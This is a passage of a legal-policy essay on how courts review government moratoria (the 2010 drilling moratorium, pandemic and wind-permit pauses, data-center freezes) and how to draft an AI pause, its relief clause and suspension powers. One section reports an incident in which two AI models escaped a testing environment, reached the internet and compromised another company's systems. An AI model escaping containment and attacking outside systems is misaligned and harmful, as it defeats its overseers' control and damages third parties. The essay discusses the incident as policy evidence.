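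A federal agency needs reasons before it acts. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), regulators had dropped a rule that required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. They reasoned that most carmakers would install automatic belts that people could detach. The Supreme Court set the decision aside because the agency had never considered the obvious alternative of requiring airbags. A decision also fails review if the agency relied on factors Congress didn't want it to consider or gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. Judges look at the administrative record, meaning the material the agency considered when it decided, and government lawyers can't supply better reasons later.

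A law that burdens speech needs substantial evidence even if Congress passed it. *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* concerned a 1992 law that made cable companies carry local broadcast stations. Congress feared that cable companies would otherwise drop the stations and put many of them out of business. In 1994 the Supreme Court said the government had to show that this harm was "real, not merely conjectural", and sent the case back for more evidence. The Court upheld the law five to four in 1997, after another 18 months of fact-finding. It gave Congress considerable leeway to make predictions, as long as they were reasonable inferences from substantial evidence.

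Courts haven't settled whether a model is speech, so Congress can't be sure which test a court will apply to an AI pause. It should therefore hold the hearings that *Turner* would require, which cost little. If Congress enacts the pause, the government may be able to add evidence during the lawsuit, as it did in *Turner*, but an agency that imposes its own pause can't count on being able to do so.

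### The drilling moratorium of May 2010

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on April 20, 2010, killing 11 workers. Oil poured from the well for almost three months. President Obama gave the Secretary of the Interior, Ken Salazar, 30 days to report on what extra safety measures offshore drilling needed.

Salazar's report of May 27 recommended a six-month moratorium on permits for new wells drilled from floating rigs, and an immediate halt at 33 wells that such rigs were already drilling. He ordered both the next day in a one-page memorandum, and on May 30 his department announced that the order applied in water deeper than 500 feet.

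Hornbeck Offshore Services, which ran supply vessels for nearly all the operators of the 33 wells, sued in June 2010 with about 40 other companies. On June 22, Judge Martin Feldman of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana granted a preliminary injunction against the moratorium in *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar*.

Salazar had much clearer authority for his moratorium than the CDC would later have for its eviction moratorium. Federal law lets the Interior Department suspend offshore operations that threaten serious, irreparable or immediate harm to life, property or the environment. Feldman objected to how the department had justified its moratorium, without deciding whether the moratorium exceeded that power.

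The expert review was one embarrassment. According to the report's summary, seven experts identified by the National Academy of Engineering had peer-reviewed its recommendations. Five of them and three other experts publicly disagreed with a blanket moratorium. The draft they had read recommended stopping only exploratory wells in more than 1,000 feet of water.

The department's acting inspector general later traced the error to an edit. According to *Report of Investigation* (Kendall, 2010), the department's draft summary had mentioned the moratorium on its first page and the peer review on its second, next to the safety recommendations that the experts had actually reviewed. The White House moved the peer-review sentence to directly after the moratorium. Department officials said they hadn't meant to mislead anyone and apologized to the experts, but by then the judge had reason to doubt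 the rest of the department's report.

Feldman also couldn't find an explanation for the 500-foot limit. The report discussed the dangers of drilling below 1,000 feet and never mentioned 500. Government lawyers pointed out that rigs have to float in water deeper than 500 feet, but the report hadn't used that fact to justify the limit. It also didn't explain how long the new safety measures would take, so nothing in it supported a pause of six months in particular.

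He objected mainly that the department had treated one accident as proof that a whole industry was dangerous. Most of the rigs had passed an inspection after the explosion. "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" he asked. He saw no sign that the department had considered a narrower measure, such as suspending individual rigs until they met the new safety rules.

Feldman was probably too quick to dismiss some of the evidence. The record included tests of shear rams, the blades that are supposed to cut through the drill pipe and seal a well in an emergency. In one study, the rams failed on three of six rigs, which suggests that the danger wasn't confined to one rig. But the department hadn't made that argument when it issued the moratorium, and Feldman found it "incomprehensible" how the tests supported a limit of 500 feet.

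### The second moratorium

On July 12, Salazar withdrew the first moratorium and issued another. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Decision memorandum regarding the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities* (2010) ran to 22 pages and defined the banned drilling by the type of blowout preventer, the large valve assembly meant to seal a well. In practice, the new moratorium covered the same rigs as the first and would expire at about the same time, on November 30.

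The new memorandum had a much better answer to the complaint about a single accident. It noted that only a few manufacturers make blowout preventers for the whole industry, and that the ones on BP's relief wells had shown unexpected problems in tests. It also gave two reasons for a pause that didn't depend on a rig's own safety record, since even a perfectly run rig would have had little help if its well had failed that summer. First, after more than 80 days, nobody had contained the BP well, and oil executives had admitted to Congress that the industry wasn't prepared to stop a deepwater blowout. Second, the cleanup was using nearly all the available equipment. BP had claimed before the spill that it could skim 491,721 barrels of oil a day, but its skimmers were averaging fewer than 900.

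Salazar explained the end date by listing what had to happen first. Engineers expected to plug the well by mid-August, some interim safety rules were due in the autumn, and the hurricane season would end on November 30. He accepted the industry's estimates of the cost of a pause and concluded that another spill would cost more.

He also considered a moratorium with defined criteria for letting lower-risk drilling resume early, but rejected it because the department didn't yet know enough to write the criteria. An agency that wants a blanket AI pause could give the same reason, but it would become less convincing as the agency learned more.

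Law professor Holly Doremus argued in Legal Planet's *Interior hits the pause button again* (2010) that the second moratorium should survive because it answered the court's main concern. The department counted 618 new documents, totaling more than 6,000 pages. The companies replied that these made up at most 22 percent of the record, and that almost everything in the new memorandum came from material available before the first moratorium. In a later order in *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar* (September 2010), Judge Feldman of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana found the companies' account more persuasive. He was also troubled that Salazar had promised a new moratorium within hours of the injunction, before considering any new information. But he expressly declined to say whether the second moratorium was valid.

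No higher court settled the matter either. In *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar* (2010), a divided U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit dismissed the appeal over the injunction because the first moratorium no longer had any effect. Salazar lifted the second on October 12, seven weeks early. According to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Salazar* press release, operators then had to show that they could get containment equipment promptly, and their chief executives had to certify compliance with the new safety rules.

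Feldman later held the department in contempt for evading his injunction and awarded Hornbeck about $530,000 in legal fees and costs. The appeals court reversed him two to one. Southwick (2013), in *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar*, explained that the injunction rested only on the department's failure to explain itself and didn't forbid a new moratorium, even an identical one. He added that the case would have been very different if Feldman had found that the department lacked the power to impose a moratorium. Judge Jennifer Elrod, dissenting, worried that the ruling would encourage the government to find creative ways around court orders.

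An agency that loses because its reasons were poor can often try again within weeks, but one that loses because it lacked authority has to go back to Congress. The companies' victory didn't get the rigs drilling again. An AI developer in the same position should ask for an injunction that also covers any substantially similar pause, though a judge may refuse to block an order that doesn't exist yet.

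### Can a court review a temporary pause?

Government lawyers often argue that a pause is too provisional for a court to review. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main statute on challenges to federal agencies, a court normally reviews only "final agency action". An action is final only if the agency has finished making its decision and the decision has legal consequences. If a pause never counted as final, an agency could stop an industry for years without having to defend its reasons.

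Courts have mostly rejected this argument. Feldman reviewed the drilling moratorium under the act even though it was due to last only six months. Judge James Cain did the same in *Louisiana v. Biden* (2024), a suit by 16 states against the Energy Department. The department had stopped deciding applications to export liquefied natural gas to countries without a free-trade agreement with the United States while it updated its studies of the exports' effects. Cain suspended the pause that July. He found that the department probably had no power to stop deciding, because the Natural Gas Act tells it to approve these exports unless they would harm the public interest. He also thought it hadn't properly explained its change of policy.

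The fullest discussion of when a pause counts as final agency action comes from a case about wind power. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump told agencies to stop issuing permits for wind projects until they had finished a broad review. Seventeen states, the District of Columbia and an industry group sued. Saris (2025) held in *State of New York v. Trump* that a pause is final if it settles what will happen until the agency makes a later decision. She cited a ruling that had treated even a 100-day pause on deportations as final. The wind pause had already lasted more than ten months, and the agencies couldn't say when it would end.

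The case was easy on the evidence because the entire administrative record consisted of the president's memorandum and one Interior Department order carrying it out. The agencies admitted that they had considered only the president's instruction. Saris quoted Feldman's complaint that he couldn't connect the drilling report's findings to the "immense scope of the moratorium". She also faulted the agencies for ignoring states and companies that had relied on the old policy. One developer, which had planned a project worth nearly $2 billion to New Jersey, had cut staff and canceled contracts.

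The judge gave a second reason for striking the pause down, which better evidence wouldn't have fixed. Agencies must decide permit applications within a reasonable time, and they can't refuse to decide them while an open-ended review continues. This rule would matter less for a pause on training, since developers don't currently need a federal license to train a model. But if a statute let developers apply for exemptions, an agency that didn't decide the applications could lose for the same reason.

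The appeals court dismissed the government's appeal in June 2026, according to *AG Campbell Secures Final Victory As Court Dismisses Trump Administration's Appeal* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026).

An agency usually can't avoid giving reasons by pointing to an order from the president. Saris recognized an exception where a statute expressly makes the agency follow the president's rules. The Supreme Court relied on such a statute in November 2025 when it let the State Department enforce a new passport policy. Congress could use the exception by giving the power to pause AI to the president personally and ordering an agency to carry out the decision. The pause would then be much harder to attack for poor reasoning, though challengers could still argue that it violated the Constitution or went beyond the statute. But a president could also lift the pause without giving reasons,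 so supporters of a long pause should probably prefer to give the power to an agency that has to justify both imposing the pause and lifting it.

### Imperial County: concerns are not a threat

In summer 2026, the supervisors of Imperial County, California, suspended all data center development on county land until mid-2027. They had faced months of protest over a large project planned by the developer Sebastian Rucci, who sued in June.

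The county had used an emergency procedure that requires a current and immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare. In a tentative ruling in August, quoted in KPBS's *Judge poised to strike down Imperial County's data center moratorium*, Judge Jeffrey Jones wrote that the county's findings identified "concerns and the possibility of conflict with regulations still being studied", but no such threat. By late September the court had struck down the moratorium, and the county was writing another to address the judge's objections, according to *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze* (Dodd, 2026). Rucci's project still had to go through an environmental review.

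Wanting to study the effects of data centers did not satisfy the emergency procedure, although it is a sensible reason for a pause and resembles the Tahoe agency's reason for stopping construction. The drafter of an AI statute can avoid this problem by choosing a trigger that the available evidence can meet. If the statute requires "a current and immediate threat", the agency must prove that today's models are about to cause harm. If it requires "reasonable grounds to believe that covered models could cause serious harm before adequate safeguards exist", the agency can rely on test results and trends. The looser wording gives the official more discretion, so the statute should also list the kinds of harm that count.

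### What the record for an AI pause should contain

These cases suggest what an agency should put in writing before it pauses AI development or deployment. Congress would be wise to cover the same points in its hearings and findings.

- **The danger.** The agency should describe specific harms, such as a model breaking into other companies' computers, and attach the incident reports and test results. "Risks from advanced AI" is about as informative as Imperial County's concerns.
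- **Why it extends beyond one developer.** This needs evidence from several companies, or evidence of a weakness that they all share.
- **The threshold.** If the pause starts at 10^26 training operations, the agency should explain why models just below that line can continue. It should also use the same number throughout.
- **The length.** The record should list the work to be done during the pause and how long each part should take.
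- **The alternatives.** These include suspending one developer, requiring better security, and letting developers apply for exemptions. The agency should explain why each would be inadequate.
- **The costs.** Developers will have signed contracts and bought chips in reliance on the old rules, and a delayed model might have helped doctors or programmers.
- **The disagreements.** The agency should include the best evidence against the pause and answer it. If outside experts review the proposal, they should see the final version and approve any sentence that describes their views.

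### How strong is the evidence from 2026?

The most dramatic item in such a record would be the incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which two of its models escaped a testing environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident". The incident would be hard to dismiss as speculation because it harmed another company and the developer responsible disclosed it.

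But a developer's lawyers would cite *Hornbeck*, because the incident involved one company and one testing environment. Anthropic or Google could ask why OpenAI's containment failure should stop their work. The models also escaped during testing, which makes the incident better evidence for stricter laboratory security than for a ban on releasing models. An agency would need OpenAI's full technical account to show whether other laboratories use similar containment and whether their models could defeat it. The AI Kill Switch Act would help with future incidents by requiring companies to report certain ones and preserve forensic records. It would also give regulators milder options, such as slowing a model down or limiting access to it, so an agency that chose a general pause would have to explain why those weren't enough.

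Evidence about a second company would help to answer that objection. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu also points to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, whose hacking abilities led the Commerce Department to restrict access. This suggests that OpenAI's models aren't the only ones with dangerous hacking abilities. But the Commerce order concerned what the models could do for their users, not an escape from a test environment. Commerce also lifted the controls after Anthropic added safeguards, so a challenger would cite the episode as evidence that a narrower measure can work.

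An agency could also quote the companies' leaders, as Salazar quoted oil executives. Barrett reports that Sam Altman told the U.N. Security Council in September that the risk of catastrophe was unacceptable whether people put it at 10 percent or 0.1 percent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised that his company would slow down as much as safety required. These statements make it awkward for either company to deny that the danger exists. But Altman gave a general opinion about risk, whereas the oil executives had admitted a specific gap in their equipment. Amodei's promise could also help the challengers, who would argue that voluntary restraint makes a legal pause unnecessary.

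The evidence against a pause includes the government's own position. The Trump administration has argued that heavy restrictions could hinder American competitiveness, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. A developer would quote that argument against any agency that later imposed a pause. An agency may change its policy after an election, as Saris accepted, but it has to acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it. If the new policy contradicts the agency's earlier findings of fact, the agency may have to give a more detailed justification.

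This evidence would easily satisfy *Beach*. An agency with clear authority would need more, mainly proof that other laboratories share OpenAI's weakness, and would have to tie the pause to specific containment work. The evidence would probably fail a test like Imperial County's, because one past incident and general warnings don't establish a current and immediate threat. The outcome under *Turner* is harder to predict. The danger of hacking is no longer conjectural, but the government would also have to show that a pause would reduce it while existing models remained in use.

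Developers hold much of the evidence an agency would need to justify a pause, such as OpenAI's records of how its models escaped. The statute should let the agency demand such evidence from developers and file it with the court under seal, with a public summary detailed enough for other developers to respond to.

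## Writing the relief clause: who decides, by what standard and how fast

In March 2026, the committee in charge of Maine's data center moratorium produced two versions of the bill. The Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "A" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307* would have stopped every project of 20 megawatts or more, with no exemptions. The other version, *Committee Amendment to H.P. 207, L.D. 307*, had the same threshold and end date but would have let developers ask the state's Public Utilities Commission for an exemption. Legislators chose the version without exemptions, and Governor Mills vetoed it over the Jay mill project.

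They had a second chance to add an exemption process, but the House voted 115 to 29 against one on April 6, according to LegiScan's *ME LD307* (2026). Representative Melanie Sachs, the bill's sponsor, had moved that amendment but voted no, as the Maine House of Representatives' *Roll Call No. 735* (2026) shows. The margin probably overstates the opposition to relief, because members who wanted the moratorium to fail had no reason to make it easier for Mills to sign.

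The Jay project might well have qualified for the exemption. Its owner bought the mill in 2023, according to the Sun Journal's *Developer of data center for Jay mill seeks exemption to proposed legislation* (2026). The veto message from the Office of the Governor of Maine (2026) describes a $550 million plan, already under contract, that would reuse the mill's buildings and electrical equipment.

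A relief clause for AI raises a problem that Maine didn't have with data centers, because a court might decide that releasing a model is speech.

### Why discretion is risky if the activity is speech

A relief clause helps the government defend against claims of unfairness. It also helps against takings claims, because owners must often seek relief before they sue. The clause helps most when the official can consider any hardship the developer raises. But if the activity is speech, a court can strike the clause down for giving the official such broad discretion. Three Supreme Court cases on speech permits set the limits on that discretion.

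Ronald Freedman showed a film at his Baltimore theater without first submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland convicted him, although it conceded that the censors would have approved the film. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It held that a censor must either license a film or go to court within a short fixed period, that the censor must prove the film is unprotected, and that the court must rule promptly. Maryland had instead left exhibitors to bring their own appeals, and in one earlier case the first court ruling alone had taken four months.

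*City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988) concerned an Ohio city's permits for newspaper boxes on sidewalks. The mayor could refuse a permit if he gave a reason, and could attach any terms he thought necessary and reasonable. The Court struck down this discretion by four to three, because the mayor could satisfy the ordinance just by writing that a box was not in the public interest. It also let the newspaper sue without applying for a permit. A developer with a speech claim could do the same, so the government would lose the advantage that a relief clause gives it in a takings case.

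Campaigners for legal marijuana, who had received some permits and been refused others, challenged Chicago's permit rule for park events of more than 50 people. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court unanimously held that the city did not have to follow the *Freedman* procedure, because the rule had nothing to do with what anyone said. Such a rule still needs standards that guide the official and let a court check the decision. Chicago's officials could refuse a permit only on listed grounds, such as a double booking or unpaid damage from an earlier event. They had to decide within 28 days and explain refusals in writing. The campaigners also objected that officials could overlook a ground for refusal to help a favored group. The Court answered that judges could deal with favoritism if a pattern of it appeared.

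An AI relief clause could fall under either *Freedman* or *Thomas*. If relief depends on training compute or on how well a company guards its model weights, the clause resembles Chicago's permit rule. If it depends on whether the model will produce instructions for making a nerve agent, a court may find that the government is judging content. A careful drafter would therefore combine Chicago's listed grounds with *Freedman*'s deadlines and burden of proof. This is less convenient for the agency, but it protects the clause under both cases.

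### Who may apply and who decides

Some developers shouldn't have to apply for relief. New York's data center order exempts medical and educational facilities as categories, which saves them paperwork and leaves officials little to decide. An AI statute could exempt safety fixes to released models in the same way.

Projects already under way are harder to treat fairly. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) compares the order with the legislature's bill, which would exempt any project that had started construction by the date the bill took effect. The order's exemption for complete applications depends on officials instead, so if two developers filed on the same day, one could be exempt and the other not because an official read one file first. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) lists this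 kind of unequal treatment among the order's unsettled legal questions. The drafter of an AI moratorium should choose an event that the developer controls and can prove, such as finishing a training run before the bill's introduction.

Maine's proposed exemption was open only to developers who had secured both a site and enough electric capacity before the act took effect. That protects developers who spent money in reliance on the old law but shuts out newcomers. A similar rule for AI would favor the few companies that already had a finished model waiting for release. A clause that lets any developer apply avoids this problem.

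Judges decided who deserved relief from the mortgage moratoria, but an agency with its own testing staff is better placed to judge a frontier model. The agency must be impartial. In *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), an Alabama board made up only of independent optometrists was about to decide whether optometrists employed by a chain could keep their licenses. The Supreme Court agreed that the members' financial interest disqualified them. A panel of experts on loan from AI companies would have the same conflict of interest whenever it ruled on a competitor's model.

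The agency also needs money to review exemption requests. According to the Maine Legislature, Maine's commission expected to spend $201,608 on consultants for these reviews, and the amendment that the House rejected in April would have let it charge filing fees. An AI agency could also charge fees, but the statute should fix the amounts. In 1992 the Supreme Court struck down a Georgia county's parade ordinance because an administrator could set the permit fee case by case.

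### Whose word counts

During the pandemic, a New York law let tenants stop an eviction by signing a declaration of hardship. The landlord generally couldn't contest the declaration or get a hearing until the law expired. In *Chrysafis v. Marks* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court blocked this part of the law during the landlords' appeal, because letting people judge their own cases ordinarily violates due process.

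The order did not affect a second New York law, which the landlords hadn't challenged. Under that law, a tenant who pleaded hardship could get much the same protection from eviction, but only after a judge had tested the claim by comparing the tenant's income before and during the pandemic and looking at savings and available government aid.

Justice Breyer, dissenting with two colleagues, argued that New York had only delayed the landlords' hearings and that the delay had less than three weeks left to run. That argument would be weaker in defense of a two-year AI moratorium. The majority's order is weaker authority than a full decision because it was a brief emergency ruling, but a Washington State court later relied on it in a case about a similar self-certification rule in Seattle.

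A clause that exempted any developer who swore that its model was safe would make the moratorium voluntary. It would not repeat New York's mistake exactly, because the public generally has no property right in keeping a model off the market, so nobody could easily claim a right to a hearing. The due process problem would arise if a rival company or a campaign group could block an exemption by swearing that a model was dangerous, and the developer had no chance to answer. The statute can let outsiders submit evidence as long as the developer sees it and can reply.

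The drafter also has to divide the burden of proof. The developer should have to produce the test results, because it has the model and the agency doesn't. But if a refusal of relief ends up in court, *Freedman* would put the burden of persuading the judge on the agency. These duties are compatible, because an application without the results is incomplete, and once the agency has them, it should be able to explain a refusal.

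### What counts as good cause

An AI statute that allowed relief "for good cause" without a further standard would be open to the same attack as Lakewood's ordinance, because an applicant couldn't tell from the phrase alone what to prove. Under the Vermont Legislature's *Senate Proposal of Amendment H.727* (2026), regulators would have to find that an electricity contract for a large data center fits the state's energy plan or that there is "good cause to permit a variance". The bill does at least require written findings, with a reason for each, that a court could review.

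Maine's proposal was much more specific. It listed nine requirements, including financing, a fair division of grid costs and no material harm to local water supplies. But it provided that the commission "may" grant an exemption if the commission determined "in its discretion" that the developer met them, so a developer who satisfied all nine would have had no clear right to an exemption. That was probably tolerable for data centers, but in an AI statute the drafter should delete "in its discretion" and change "may" to "shall".

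Broad principles would be worse than Maine's wording. In September 2026 Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, chose case-by-case review over a moratorium for data centers of 25 megawatts or more. CBS News' *Moore signs executive order establishing Maryland's data center policy* reports that officials will judge each project on five principles, including "community voice". An official could use that principle to refuse almost any unpopular project. It would be hard to defend using it to refuse an AI model whose political answers had offended people.

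A workable AI standard would name measurable facts. The developer might have to show that its model scores below a published limit on tests of how much it helps with biological weapons, or that the model can't break into a specified set of protected computers. The drafter should leave out "public benefit" because that term invites the official to decide whose speech is worth hearing.

A closed list of grounds for relief can't cover cases nobody foresaw, and those cases are the main reason to have a relief clause. The statute can reduce this problem by letting the agency add a ground through a published rule that applies to every developer. Making a rule takes longer than granting a single exception, but the agency can't tailor it so easily to favor one developer.

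### Conditions and trial runs

An official can grant relief on conditions instead of choosing between a full release and a refusal. Maine's commission could have attached conditions to protect electricity and gas customers, water supplies and the reliability of the grid. An exempt data center would have had to go back for approval before using more electricity than its petition stated. An AI statute could likewise tie relief to the version of a model the agency tested, so a developer who trained the model further would have to apply again.

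Conditions can also produce evidence the regulator lacks. In February 1976 the U.S. transportation secretary, William Coleman, had to decide whether the Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner, could land in the United States. He was unsure how people near airports would react to the noise, so he allowed a trial of up to 16 months. British Airways and Air France could each fly twice a day to Kennedy Airport in New York and once a day to Dulles, near Washington. They had to observe a night curfew and could not fly supersonically over land. Flights would stop at once in an emergency.

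The Dulles trial produced evidence for both sides. In the first year, the airport received 1,387 complaints about the Concorde, although only about 1,000 people lived in the area that officials had expected to be noisy. But the measured vibrations were weaker than Coleman had predicted. Releasing an AI model in stages, first to a few hundred screened users and then to more, could similarly show how people misuse it. A staged release would suit risks that appear gradually, but not a model that a single user could use to cause a catastrophe. A developer also can't recall published model weights if the trial goes badly.

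The statute should allow only conditions on relief that address the danger that justified the moratorium. If the agency could impose any condition it thought appropriate, an official could require a developer to change its model's answers about immigration before release.

### When the official doesn't decide

The Concorde trial didn't begin in New York as planned. In March 1976 the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which ran Kennedy Airport, banned the plane for up to six months while it studied the noise. The authority already had a noise limit of 112 decibels, on a scale adjusted for how loud people find a sound, and tests suggested that the Concorde could meet it. But the authority thought this limit might not account for the plane's low rumble, which rattled dishes.

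The authority's consultant worked out how to estimate the rattling but not how much the noise and rattling together would annoy people. He said finding out would take six months to a year and cost $500,000 to $1 million. The authority never paid for the work. In March 1977 it postponed its decision to "a later date", and in July, five days before a court hearing on the delay, it extended the ban indefinitely.

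A federal appeals court ended the ban that September. Chief Judge Irving Kaufman (1977), in *British Airways Board and Compagnie Nationale Air France v. the Port Authority*, wrote that the Concorde was in danger of being "studied into obsolescence". He asked whether the authority's studies would settle the question in the reasonably foreseeable future. They would not, because nobody was conducting them. The authority could still adopt a new noise limit, provided the limit applied fairly to every aircraft.

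Judge Walter Mansfield agreed with the result but thought the Port Authority had acted in good faith, and he would have upheld a truly temporary ban. In his view, the authority was stuck because it had too little evidence to ban the plane permanently and too little data to write a sound standard. An AI regulator could easily end up in the same position, and good faith wouldn't save its moratorium from a judge who followed Mansfield. But the regulator would have more discretion than the Port Authority, because federal law gave airports only a narrow role in regulating aircraft and required them to treat airlines fairly.

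Officials can also stop an industry without announcing a ban. Between 1999 and 2003 the European Communities, the trade body of what is now the European Union, approved no new genetically modified crops. The United States and other exporters complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The Europeans denied that any moratorium existed, according to the U.S. Trade Representative's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, but a WTO panel found in 2006 that one did. According to InforMEA, a United Nations database on environmental treaties, nobody had formally adopted the moratorium, but five member countries, the European Commission or both had kept applications from being completed.

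The panel treated the moratorium as a decision about procedure and found that it had breached a trade agreement by causing undue delay. It rejected other claims against the moratorium. The agreement wouldn't help an AI company, because it concerns food safety and plant and animal health and because private companies can't bring WTO cases. The ruling is still useful against an official who argues that no one can challenge a decision that hasn't been made. The National Agricultural Law Center notes that the agreement also requires governments to publish their procedures and communicate promptly with applicants. An AI statute should impose the same duties and give the agency perhaps ten days to tell a developer what is missing from its application. Otherwise the agency could avoid its deadline by calling every application incomplete.

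Both rulings came late. The airlines lost a year and a half of New York flights. The WTO panel made no recommendation about the general moratorium because, according to the research institute IISD, the Europeans had ended it by approving a type of sweet maize in 2004. Maine's exemption clause had no deadline either, so the commission could have defeated a good application by not ruling on it before the moratorium expired. A drafter should set a deadline in the statute and specify what happens if the agency misses it.

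If the agency's silence counts as a refusal, the developer can go to court at once, but the moratorium still applies during the lawsuit. In a speech case, that lets an official keep someone quiet by doing nothing. If silence counts as approval, the agency has a strong reason to hurry, but a dangerous model might be approved if an examiner is ill and misses the deadline. Developers could also send thousands of pages of test results in the hope that the agency runs out of time.

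*Freedman* suggests a better arrangement. If the agency refuses relief or misses its deadline, it has a few days to ask a court to continue the stop. If the agency doesn't ask, the developer may proceed. An overworked agency can file that request much faster than it can finish a safety review. The developer gets a judge's decision without having to sue, and a dangerous model stays off the market in the meantime.

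The statute should also deal with challenges to exemptions that the agency grants. A federal court will hear such a challenge only from someone whom the exemption harms. A competitor still subject to the moratorium would often qualify because it would lose customers to the exempt company. Members of the public would usually find it harder to show a specific injury.

### Lobbying for exemptions

Critics of relief clauses worry that companies will capture the official who grants relief. The risk is greater in AI than in most industries. Few companies build frontier models, and the agency would have to hire its testers from the same small group of experts that those companies hire from. An exemption would also be worth more than an ordinary permit, because a developer that could release a new model while its rivals had to wait would have the market for new models to itself.

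A blanket rule moves the lobbying to the legislature and the governor. In Maine, the owner of the Jay mill sought an exemption in the bill itself. Town leaders and three county commissioners urged Mills to veto the bill, according to The Maine Monitor's *Jay data center can proceed after clearing legislative hurdle*. The state's chamber of commerce also asked for a veto, as Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers* reports. Sachs said the drafters wrote even the supposedly blanket version so that work could continue on a data center at the former Loring Air Force Base, according to the Sun Journal.

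After the veto, McGuireWoods' *Maine’s Near-Miss on Data Center Moratorium Is Wake-Up Call to Industry* (2026) urged developers to approach likely sponsors before they filed any bill, and to build relationships with governors, regulators and local officials. The firm sells this kind of lobbying, so it has an interest in exaggerating the need for it. Still, its advice is further evidence that companies will lobby whoever has the power to help them, whichever form the moratorium takes.

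The main difference is how much successful lobbying can change. Under Maine's rejected clause, supporters of the Jay project could have won permission for one data center, but under the blanket bill they helped defeat the moratorium for the whole state. Sachs objected that protecting one project had put all electricity customers at risk. Her criticism also applies to the legislature, which gave the governor no option between a blanket moratorium and none at all.

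Companies can lobby an agency again with every application, a problem that publicity helps to reduce. Maryland plans a public website, updated monthly, that names each data center's developer and parent company and tracks the progress of the state's response. An AI agency could publish each application, every meeting with the applicant and the reasons for the decision, leaving out details that would help someone build a weapon. Companies would still lobby, but a rival or a journalist could compare two similar applications and ask why only one succeeded.

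### A specimen clause

The following clause would suit a federal moratorium on deploying frontier models. It assumes that other sections define "covered model" and exempt safety fixes.

> (a) Any developer may apply to the Director to deploy a covered model during the moratorium.
>
> (b) The Director shall grant the application for good cause, which means test results showing that the model stays within the published danger limits. The Director may not consider viewpoint and may impose only conditions needed to keep the model within those limits.
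>
> (c) The Director shall publish a reasoned decision within 45 days of receiving the required results.
>
> (d) After a refusal or missed deadline, the developer may deploy on the tenth day unless the Director has petitioned the district court. The ban on deploying the model then continues until the court rules, but for no more than 60 days. The Director bears the burden of proof.

"Any developer" opens the process to newcomers as well as companies with a finished model. "The Director" makes one official accountable, and the statute should bar that official from holding shares in AI companies.

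"Shall grant" gives a developer who meets the standard a right to relief. "Good cause, which means" limits the grounds for relief to those listed, and "test results" requires more than the developer's word. "Published danger limits" lets everyone know the standard in advance, but if the Director never publishes any limits, nobody can meet the standard and the moratorium becomes a blanket one. The statute should contain interim limits that apply until the Director replaces them.

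If most new models can meet those limits, the clause turns the moratorium into a licensing system. Supporters of a real pause would set them so that only unusually safe or specialized models qualify.

"May not consider viewpoint" is meant to prevent political favoritism. A court could still decide that a limit on weapons advice regulates content, so paragraph (d) follows *Freedman*. "Only conditions needed" prevents the Director from bargaining for unrelated favors.

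Requiring a "reasoned decision" gives the court something to review, and requiring its publication lets rivals compare results. The 45-day deadline is a compromise. Chicago needed no more than 28 days to decide on a rally, and Executive Order 14409 allows up to 30 for early government access to a model. A full set of safety tests could take longer than 45 days, but the period starts only when the developer delivers "the required results", so the Director's staff would mostly be checking finished work.

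"Refusal or missed deadline" removes any advantage in staying silent. The Director then has ten days to go to court. "For at most 60 days" guards against delay by the judge too. A judge who needs more time can still issue a preliminary injunction, but only after finding that the Director is likely to win.

Supporters of a moratorium will like the last sentence least, because if the evidence about a model is evenly balanced, the Director loses and the developer may release it. But the Director has to prove only that the model exceeds a published limit, not that it would cause a disaster. If the Supreme Court holds that releasing a model isn't speech, Congress could safely shift the burden to the developer.

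## Ordering a single developer to stop

An official needs legal authority to suspend a single developer's work, even though a suspension order, unlike the specimen clause, doesn't depend on a general ban. No federal statute clearly gives officials that power over AI models, so the Commerce Department relied on export law when it acted against Anthropic in June 2026.

Two bipartisan bills introduced in the U.S. House on July 23, 2026, would create this power. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, mostly concerns audits and incident reports, but section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their models, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so.

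Neither bill had advanced far by early autumn. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In August, the other bill's sponsor was still pressing for a vote, according to *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Both bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

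### Two suspension powers before Congress

| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act (text of July 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Official | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Trigger | An "imminent catastrophic risk" from developing, deploying or internally using a model | A "covered incident" that has already occurred |
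| Notice | Notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close | None required |
| Duration | Up to 45 days for a provisional order, then 90 days, renewable | No limit |
| Appeal to the department | Hearing if the developer asks within 10 days; ruling within 30 days of the request | Petition within 48 hours; ruling within 5 days, and silence counts as refusal |
| Appeal to a court | Federal trial court in Washington, D.C., once the order is final | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days |
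| Maximum penalty | $10 million a day; 10 years in prison for willful violations | $20 million a day |

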